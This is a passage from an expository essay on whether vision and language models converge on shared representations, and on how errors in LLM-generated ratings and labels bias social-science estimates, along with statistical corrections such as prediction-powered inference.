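Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and an LLM, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between CKA and the LLMs' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on the distances between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models are converging on which items are near each other.

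You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that the local and global measures in this comparison also differ in a second way, because the local one ignores distances and the global one uses them. They introduced a global measure that ignores distances too. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counts the links that two models share. Agreement on links rose with capability much as agreement on neighbours did, and it weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure is less global than it seems.

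In October, Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction itself. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Both correlations rest on only three model sizes, so neither is precise. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. In the middle layers of another family, BLOOMZ, normalising the vectors differently reversed the trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

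Differences between two models' distances would be less serious if one set could be converted into the other, as a thermometer's readings can be converted into those of one that shows the square of the temperature. Shi and colleagues looked for an increasing function that converts a vision model's squared distances into an LLM's. The function typically removed only about 0.1% or less of the disagreement beyond what a straight line removed. The models' distances therefore differ in which pairs are further apart, as well as in scale.

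### Agreement on categories but not on details

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse, because the ten nearest of 1,024 items are the closest 1% of the collection. A small collection may contain only a few cars, so two models may agree on the neighbours of a photograph of a car simply because both place it near the other cars. In a larger collection, the nearest item may be another car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for an LLM.

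Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for the neighbours of the same 1,024 items in collections of up to 15 million. As the collection grew, the overlap between one vision model and one LLM fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. The overlap stayed about the same when they counted the closest 1% of each collection as neighbours, which is 150,000 items in the largest. An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, but models with the same geometry would agree at every scale. Pairs of vision models and pairs of LLMs kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding items doesn't by itself explain the fall.

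In the six-city example, there is agreement on the closest neighbours but not on the overall layout. Koepke and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with vision models and LLMs agreeing on broad categories but disagreeing within them. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing information in the captions doesn't seem to fully explain the disagreement.

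They also repeated the original comparison with 55 LLMs, including recent ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the newer models' agreement with the vision model levelled off instead of following the earlier trend. The trend partly continued on measures closer to predicting text. They used the same vision model throughout, so the results don't rule out further convergence if both kinds of model improve.

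The choice of items affects all these scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that measured similarity depends on the test data as well as on the models, and that researchers have not agreed on what models are converging towards.

### Languages that share only their upper rules

In real data, nobody knows exactly what images and captions have in common. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built artificial languages whose shared structure they knew. Each sentence starts as one symbol. In each round, rules replace every symbol with two others, so four rounds produce 16 tokens. Two languages share the rules for the early rounds but have different rules and symbols for the later ones. A sentence and its translation therefore share the structure set in the early rounds but have no tokens in common.

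Doshi and colleagues trained one transformer on each language, then gave the two networks translations of the same sentences. The networks' neighbours hardly matched in the first layers, matched best in the middle layers and diverged again towards the end. This pattern arises because the best way to predict the next token is to work upwards from the tokens already seen to the hidden symbols, then back down to the next token. The hidden symbols that both languages share are therefore most prominent in the middle layers.

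Agreement increased with the number of shared rounds and with the amount of training data. All the networks had the same architecture, so architecture alone can't explain why agreement varied. These results are good evidence that a shared hidden cause can make separately trained models agree, even if their data have no tokens in common.

Shared neighbours did not guarantee shared coordinates when Doshi and colleagues trained a single network on both languages. A probe fitted to the hidden symbols in one language failed on the other unless the training data included sentences that mixed the two. The rarer these mixed sentences were, the more data the network needed.

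The hidden rules in this experiment don't describe anything outside the languages. Models trained on two real languages could agree in the same way if the languages shared a myth instead of a fact. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) gives the example of dragons. The vector for the English word "dragon" is close to those for "serpent" and "monster", the vector for its Portuguese counterpart is close to those for "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents and monsters. The agreement comes from a shared tradition of stories and pictures.

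Huh and colleagues could reply that people do write about and draw dragons, so a statistical model of reality should include this. But then the models agree about what people write and draw, and a researcher who wants to learn about animals needs another reason to trust them.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure, take no position on whether it is accurate, and reject the claim that it is fundamental to reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence. Measurement only requires the structure to be accurate. For example, someone can measure distances between cities without believing that cities are fundamental.

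### How much agreement is worth

Models can agree because they share an error, as two thermometers in the sun do. Write each instrument's reading as

rᵢ = t + s + eᵢ,

where t is the true value, s an error that all the instruments share, and eᵢ an error of its own. The difference between two readings is e₁ − e₂. The shared error cancels, so no amount of agreement can reveal how large it is.

The following invented example shows how much this matters. Several models judge which of two letters is more worried, and each is right 80% of the time. Before asking them, we consider the two answers equally likely. If all the models give the same answer, the probability that it is right depends on how they make mistakes:

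| How the models make mistakes | Two models agree | Five models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 94% | 99.9% |
| Half the time all from one shared source, otherwise independently | 86% | 85% |
| Always from one shared source | 80% | 80% |

In the middle row, agreement among five models is slightly weaker evidence than agreement among two, because it is also a sign that all five relied on the shared source. Adding one model trained on different data would help more than adding several similar ones.

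Real models have many possible sources of shared error. Ramidi and Scharp mention that people design cameras for the light they can see and microphones for the sounds they can hear. Training methods may also impose similar geometry on different data. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP vision models, which learn from images and text together, agreed more with LLMs than other vision models did, and that this agreement fell after further training to classify images.

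The way networks are trained can determine whether they agree, even when they learn from the same kind of data. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct their input. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs of runs met their standards for agreement on neighbours or distances, at any finite sample size. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably once each network had at least 4,096 examples. Because the penalty contains no information about the world, disagreement is also weak evidence against a model, as one would expect if predictions do not determine every distance.

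Koepke and colleagues' results suggest that models agree most closely when their agreement is least informative. Two LLMs agree closely, but they may have been trained on many of the same texts. A vision model and an LLM are trained on more independent data, and they agree mainly on broad categories. Their agreement is moderately good evidence that these categories reflect something outside either model, although people chose both what to photograph and what to write. By the same reasoning, five LLMs that agree on how worried a letter sounds provide much less evidence than five independent measurements would.

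### What one can infer from shared neighbours

If two models place the same items near each other, and other evidence shows that these items are close in reality, a researcher can use either model to cluster or search texts. The researcher can also interpolate, for example by estimating an unfamiliar city's latitude from the average latitude of its nearest neighbours in the model. The estimate becomes less precise as the neighbours' latitudes spread out, so it is of little use if they range from Rome to Oslo.

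Models that agree on which items are nearest neighbours can still disagree about longer distances. In the example of the six cities, both models pair Rome with Naples, but they disagree about whether Rome or Cairo is closer to Oslo. Shared neighbours therefore don't justify using a paper's distance from earlier work to measure how novel it is, or comparing the average distances of two groups. If the models share only broad categories, a researcher can't rely on the closest match within a category either.

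### Experiments that could settle the question

Ramidi and Scharp propose building simulated worlds with known properties and producing images, sounds and text from each. Comparing languages, cultures and perhaps species would show which patterns depend on a particular way of life. The advantage of a simulated world is that researchers can change one cause of agreement at a time.

For instance, they could create a map of imaginary towns and have simulated travellers write reports about them. They would train several models on separate sets of reports and compare the distances between towns inside the models. Then they would make each of the following changes and train new models:

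| Change | If the distances follow the map | If they follow habits of writing | If they follow the training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New travellers with different habits, same map | Stay the same | Change | Stay the same |
| New map, same habits | Change | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| New training method, same reports | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |

Real models will probably show a mixture, and the size of each change would indicate how much each cause contributes. The researchers could also give all the travellers the same false belief, for example that a southern town lies in the north. Models trained on the travellers' reports should then agree in placing the town in the north. If models trained on simulated photographs of the landscape placed it in the south, the disagreement would expose the error.

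A simpler test needs only existing models and real cities. A researcher could give several models many sets of three cities, ask which two in each set are closest together, and record how often the answer is right when all the models agree. Comparing this with the accuracy of single models would show how much agreement adds to the reliability of an answer about geography. The result might not apply to worry, since people can use maps to correct their mistakes about cities.

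## How distorted readings lead to wrong conclusions

After rating how worried each letter sounds, researchers usually use the ratings in a further analysis, such as comparing two towns or testing whether worried people spend longer at public hearings. The same error in the ratings may be harmless in one analysis and reverse the result of another.

### Averages can reverse although the order is right

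Suppose two letters from town A each have a true worry value of 10, and two from town B have values of 0 and 18. Town A has the higher average, 10 against 9. An instrument that squares every value still ranks the four letters correctly, but the averages become 100 for town A and 162 for town B, so town B now seems more worried.

The reversal comes from the spread of the values. The average of the squares is the square of the average plus the variance, which gives 10² + 0 = 100 for town A and 9² + 81 = 162 for town B. Squaring therefore favours the town whose letters differ more, while a distortion that compresses high values, such as a square root, favours the town whose letters are more alike.

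Some comparisons of averages cannot be reversed by any distortion that preserves the order of the ratings. To identify them, researchers can sort each town's letters from least to most worried and pair them by rank. If one town's letter expresses at least as much worry as the other's in every pair, that town's average cannot fall below the other's. In the example, the pairs are 10 and 0, then 10 and 18. Each town has the higher rating in one pair, so the comparison of averages depends on the spacing between ratings. Researchers can run this check on the distorted ratings because it uses only their order.

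### Asking a model for a number

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, studied how LLMs distort ratings. They used three sets of political texts that people had compared in pairs. One consisted of 334 survey answers about immigration, which people had compared for fear, anxiety or worry. The others were campaign advertisements, compared for negativity, and statements in congressional hearings, compared for grandstanding. From these comparisons, the researchers estimated a score z for each text with the Bradley–Terry model, in which text i beats text j with probability

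P(i beats j) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ)].

Five LLMs rated the same texts from 1 to 9, and their ratings bunched at a few numbers, which differed between models. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements it rated either a 1 or an 8. Training text may partly explain this bunching. In one large text collection, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent".

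Bunching can also reverse the order of two averages. Suppose a model gives a 1 to every letter with a true worry value below 5 and an 8 to every letter above 5. If one town's two letters have true values of 4 and 4, and another town's have 1 and 6, the first town has the higher true average (4 versus 3.5) but the lower model average (1 versus 4.5). The model's average depends only on the share of letters above 5.

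The LLMs produced better scores when they compared pairs of texts than when they wrote a number for each text. With five examples in the prompt, probability-weighted ratings worked at least as well as pairwise comparison, and they needed far fewer queries. People, by contrast, judge more reliably when they compare pairs. A much smaller model that Licht and colleagues trained on 2,000 human comparisons matched or beat nearly all the prompted models at ranking texts.

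Llama-3.3-70B was so certain of its ratings that weighting barely changed them. These are the weighted scores for the advertisements, without examples in the prompt:

| Model | Rank correlation with human-based scores | Root mean square error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.89 | 0.29 |

The two models rank the advertisements about equally well, but Llama's errors are more than twice as large. Some of the apparent errors in the study may come from mistakes in the human-based scores. Licht and colleagues had four new annotators, two of them from the research team, judge pairs of survey answers on which an LLM and the human-based scores strongly disagreed. The annotators sided with the LLM in the vast majority of cases.

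### Random error flattens a slope

Random error tends to cancel out in an average, but it doesn't cancel out when a rating is the explanatory variable in a regression. Suppose the time y that a writer spends at a hearing depends on the writer's worry x:

y = α + βx + u,

where u stands for everything else that affects y and is unrelated to x. The researcher has only a rating r = x + e, whose random error e is unrelated to x and u. Regressing y on r gives the slope

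Cov(r, y) / Var(r) = β Var(x) / [Var(x) + Var(e)].

The error is unrelated to y, so it adds nothing to the covariance, but it increases the variance of the ratings. If the error varies as much as the worry, so that Var(e) = Var(x), the slope is β/2.

For example, let half the writers have a worry of 1 and stay for 10 minutes, and the other half have a worry of 3 and stay for 30 minutes. The true slope is 10 minutes per point. Now let each rating be one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability:

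| Rating | True worry of these writers | Average stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 2 | 1 or 3, equally often | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 3 | 30 minutes |

The slope is now 5 minutes per point, and rating more letters won't change it. A researcher who knows that half the variance in the ratings is error can correct the slope by moving each rating halfway towards the average. Ratings of 0, 2 and 4 become 1, 2 and 3, and the slope returns to 10. But it is hard to find out how much of the variance is error. Repeating a prompt reveals only the errors that change between runs, so an LLM that repeats the same large mistakes would seem to need no correction.

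The slope can also come out too steep. For example, an LLM might overrate worry in letters that mention the hearing, and the people who mention it may also stay longest. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) proves that bias does not always simply flatten the slope when the explanatory variable is a model's prediction.

When worry is the outcome instead, random error of this kind makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. Yes-or-no labels are an exception. If an LLM flips each label with probability p, a true share of q becomes p + (1 − 2p)q, so any difference between two groups is multiplied by 1 − 2p. With 15% of labels flipped, 70% of the difference remains.

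### Error that differs between groups

Errors can also create a difference between groups that are really the same, because

observed difference = true difference + difference in average error.

Suppose half the letters in each of two towns express worry, and an LLM never finds worry where there is none. It detects 95% of the worried letters from town A but only 75% of those from town B, where people write more ironically. It therefore labels 47.5% of town A's letters and 37.5% of town B's as worried. With 1,000 letters from each town, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 4 percentage points, so this false difference of 10 points looks well established. Collecting more letters would narrow the margin of error without correcting the difference.

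The LLM in this example labels 92.5% of the letters correctly. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* warns that even 95% accuracy doesn't prevent serious bias if the errors are related to the variables under study. An LLM could mislabel every letter from a group that supplies 5% of them and still be 95% accurate overall.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated the problem with 10,000 medical records, half of them from patients who received a new drug. Three imaginary annotators labelled each record for a side effect. A logistic regression then estimated how much the drug raised the log-odds of the side effect, where the true increase was 1.0.

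| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects with the drug, 1% without it | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the drug, 30% without it | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator comes closest to the true effect. The other two are almost equally accurate, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look more dangerous. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that real LLMs also erred in different directions when labelling social texts. Some were too lenient and others too neutral, and the paper warns that changing models partway through a project could reverse the project's conclusion.

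### Rerunning studies with labels from models

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 LLMs redo 37 labelling tasks from published social-science research, using several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with the original labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

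| Source of labels | Finds an effect where the original labels show none | Misses an effect | Reverses an effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, so hypotheses with and without a real effect count equally. By this measure, the best models led to a wrong conclusion a little less than a third of the time, and the smallest did hardly better than random labels. High accuracy did not guarantee a low risk, since in one task some combinations with an F1 of about 0.93 still had a risk of 50%.

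A researcher could also deliberately choose a model and prompt that produce the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. For 68.3% of the real effects, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried.

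These rates depend on a strict definition of a changed conclusion. If the original labels give a p-value of 0.04 and an LLM's labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as changed, although the two estimates may be almost equal. Using only 1,000 of the original labels, which are correct by definition in this study, still carried a risk of about 20%. The models tested are also no longer current. Larger models did better, but with diminishing gains, so newer ones have probably reduced the risk without removing it.

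Yang and Wang reran two published studies with eight LLMs each. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils. The effect of the programme was 0.44 when humans scored the pupils' essays. Every LLM's scores also gave a positive effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Random error may explain part of the shortfall, because such effects are usually expressed in standard deviations, and noise that widens the spread of scores makes the effect look smaller. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, did not give the estimate closest to the human result.

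The other study found that Russian state television was more likely to credit officials with good economic news than to connect them with bad news. When eight LLMs labeled the news items, the labels from two of them reversed this finding. Those two may have interpreted "attributed" differently in the instruction to identify news "attributed" to officials, since pairs of annotators, human or LLM, disagreed on 29% to 66% of the items. The original labels came from crowdworkers, so the reversal doesn't prove that the two models were wrong.

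Many published results could have similar problems. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used LLMs for 50 measurement tasks. For 29 of the tasks, the papers named the concept without defining it. They reported no validation for eight tasks, and for most of the rest they compared the LLM with reference labels, but in one case the comparison covered only 50 of 68,000 posts.

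### Correcting an estimate with trusted labels

Researchers can remove much of this bias if they obtain trusted labels for a random sample of the texts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for doing so. Write Ŷ for the model's label and Y for the trusted one. To estimate an average, one computes

θ̂ = (average Ŷ over the texts without trusted labels) + (average of Y − Ŷ over the sample).

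Suppose readers find worry in 52% of a random sample of 200 letters, while an LLM finds it in 46% of the same letters and in 45% of 9,800 others. Prediction-powered inference adds the 6-point difference in the sample to the LLM's 45%, giving an estimate of 51%. Because the sample is random, the LLM's average error in it is an unbiased estimate of its average error elsewhere. The method therefore gives valid confidence intervals without any assumption about the LLM's accuracy. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) notes that survey statisticians know the formula for averages as the difference estimator.

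Applied to each of the two towns above, with trusted labels for 100 letters per town, the method gives:

| Data used | Expected difference between towns | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| LLM labels for all 2,000 letters | 10 points | ±4.3 |
| Trusted labels for 200 letters | 0 | ±13.9 |
| Both, with the correction | 0 | ±8.5 |

How much the LLM adds depends on its accuracy. If half of 10,000 letters express worry and an LLM mislabels 10% of the letters, equally often in each direction, the correction makes 200 trusted labels as informative as about 475 would be without it. If the LLM mislabels 25%, the gain disappears. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) therefore multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which gives the original formula. With the best λ, the LLM that is wrong 25% of the time still makes 200 trusted labels as informative as about 265. But choosing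 λ from few trusted labels adds error. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data with 27 trusted labels, the model's predictions help only if their correlation with the truth is above 0.2.

*Design-based supervised learning* uses the same idea for regressions. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each text's label with

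Ỹ = ĝ + (R/π)(Y − ĝ).

Here ĝ is a prediction of the trusted label, based on the LLM's label and other information about the text. R is 1 if an expert has labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing the text for expert labelling. Suppose π is 0.02 and ĝ is 0.7 for a letter that an expert would label 1. If the letter isn't chosen, Ỹ is 0.7. If it is chosen, Ỹ is 0.7 + 0.3/0.02 = 15.7. A label of 15.7 makes no sense for one letter, but over both possibilities Ỹ averages 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 15.7 = 1, which is the expert's label. The researcher then uses Ỹ as the outcome of the regression.

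The guarantee requires each text's probability of being sampled, π, to be known and above zero. Researchers may sample difficult letters more often, but they may not pick only the ones that interest them. They must also keep the letters used to train or tune the model separate from those used to correct it, or rotate them so that no letter helps predict its own label. If someone chooses a prompt because it works well on the trusted sample, the LLM's errors there will be unusually small and the correction will be too weak.

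Egami and colleagues tested the correction method on 18 datasets. In one, an LLM detected misinformation with 78% accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true share of misinformation only 0.6% of the time when based on the LLM's labels alone, but 96.2% of the time when corrected with 100 expert labels. The corrected estimates had a root mean square error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone, so most of the benefit came from those labels.

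Baumann and colleagues found less favourable results for corrections of this kind. The corrections greatly reduced false positives, in some cases to the intended 5%, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than uncorrected analyses did. Some of this increase in missed effects is unavoidable, because uncorrected analyses detect many effects by overstating their precision. More worryingly, 1,000 human labels alone did better on average than any method that added an LLM. With enough data, a well-tuned correction should be no worse than the human labels it uses, so this suggests that estimating the correction can do more harm than good in samples of this size.

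Two papers from November 2026 extend the corrections. *Beyond Hard Labels* shows that keeping an LLM's probabilities for all the labels, instead of only its top choice, can affect how precise the corrected estimate is. *Who Is the Regression About?* deals with labels used as explanatory variables. If an LLM misses some of the worried writers, it moves them from the worried group into the comparison group. The paper recommends measuring the errors separately in different parts of the data, with auditors who don't know the outcome.

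### When the trusted labels are wrong or missing

All these corrections adjust the results to match the trusted labels, so the corrected results can be only as valid as those labels. If readers judge how worried a letter sounds, a corrected estimate describes how worried the letters sound to readers, even if the researcher wanted to know how worried the writers were. If readers mistake a dialect for anger and the LLM doesn't, the correction will add the readers' mistake to the results. And if the readers' ratings convey only order, a corrected average still depends on the arbitrary spacing between the rating values.

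*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) addresses careless or inconsistent labelling. Ordinary coders label a random sample of the texts, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. The method uses the expert's decisions to adjust the coders' labels, then uses the adjusted labels to correct the LLM's. In simulations where the coders' labels contained useful information, this reduced the error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert's decisions. Chew and Williams point out that the guarantee applies to the label their review procedure would assign. It is a separate assumption that the procedure captures the intended construct.

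Some constructs have no trusted labels. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, instead use at least three imperfect measurements, such as labels from three different LLMs. The pattern of agreement among these measurements can reveal how often each is wrong, but only under a strong condition. Their errors must be independent among texts with the same true label and the same observed features, such as length or the text's embedding. The method can still work if all the LLMs do badly on long letters, because it can take length into account. But if they all miss a kind of irony that the features don't capture, their agreement will make them look more accurate than they are. With more than three measurements, researchers can test some consequences of the condition.

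### When a distorted reading is good enough

Ranking requires only the right order, not an accurate average or slope, so Licht and colleagues consider Llama's bunched scores less of a concern for ranking than for measuring distances. Bunching still limits how finely one can rank, since an LLM that gives 300 of 1,000 letters an 8 can't identify the top ten of those 300.

Prediction can tolerate even more distortion. An LLM's worry rating might mostly reflect the length of a letter, but if it reliably predicts who will attend the hearing, a council can use it to decide how many chairs to put out. The prediction could fail once people use chatbots to lengthen their letters, so the council should keep comparing it with actual attendance. Egami and colleagues accept that uncorrected machine-learning predictions may be better for someone who cares only about the typical size of the error and doesn't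 need unbiased estimates or valid confidence intervals.

In screening, a model selects items and people check them. Suppose 200 of 10,000 letters need an urgent reply, and an LLM flags 600 letters that include 190 of these. Staff who read only the flagged letters avoid 94% of the reading and miss ten urgent letters. To estimate how many they missed, they need to read some of the other 9,400. If they read 500 of these at random and find nothing urgent, they could still have missed up to about 56, at 95% confidence. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what happens to people whose urgent letters go unanswered.

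Unequal errors matter in screening as well. If the LLM detects 95% of the urgent letters from town A and 75% of those from town B, an urgent letter from town B is five times as likely to be overlooked. Someone who compares the towns using only the flagged letters will also undercount town B's urgent letters more than town A's, even if the staff read every flagged letter correctly.
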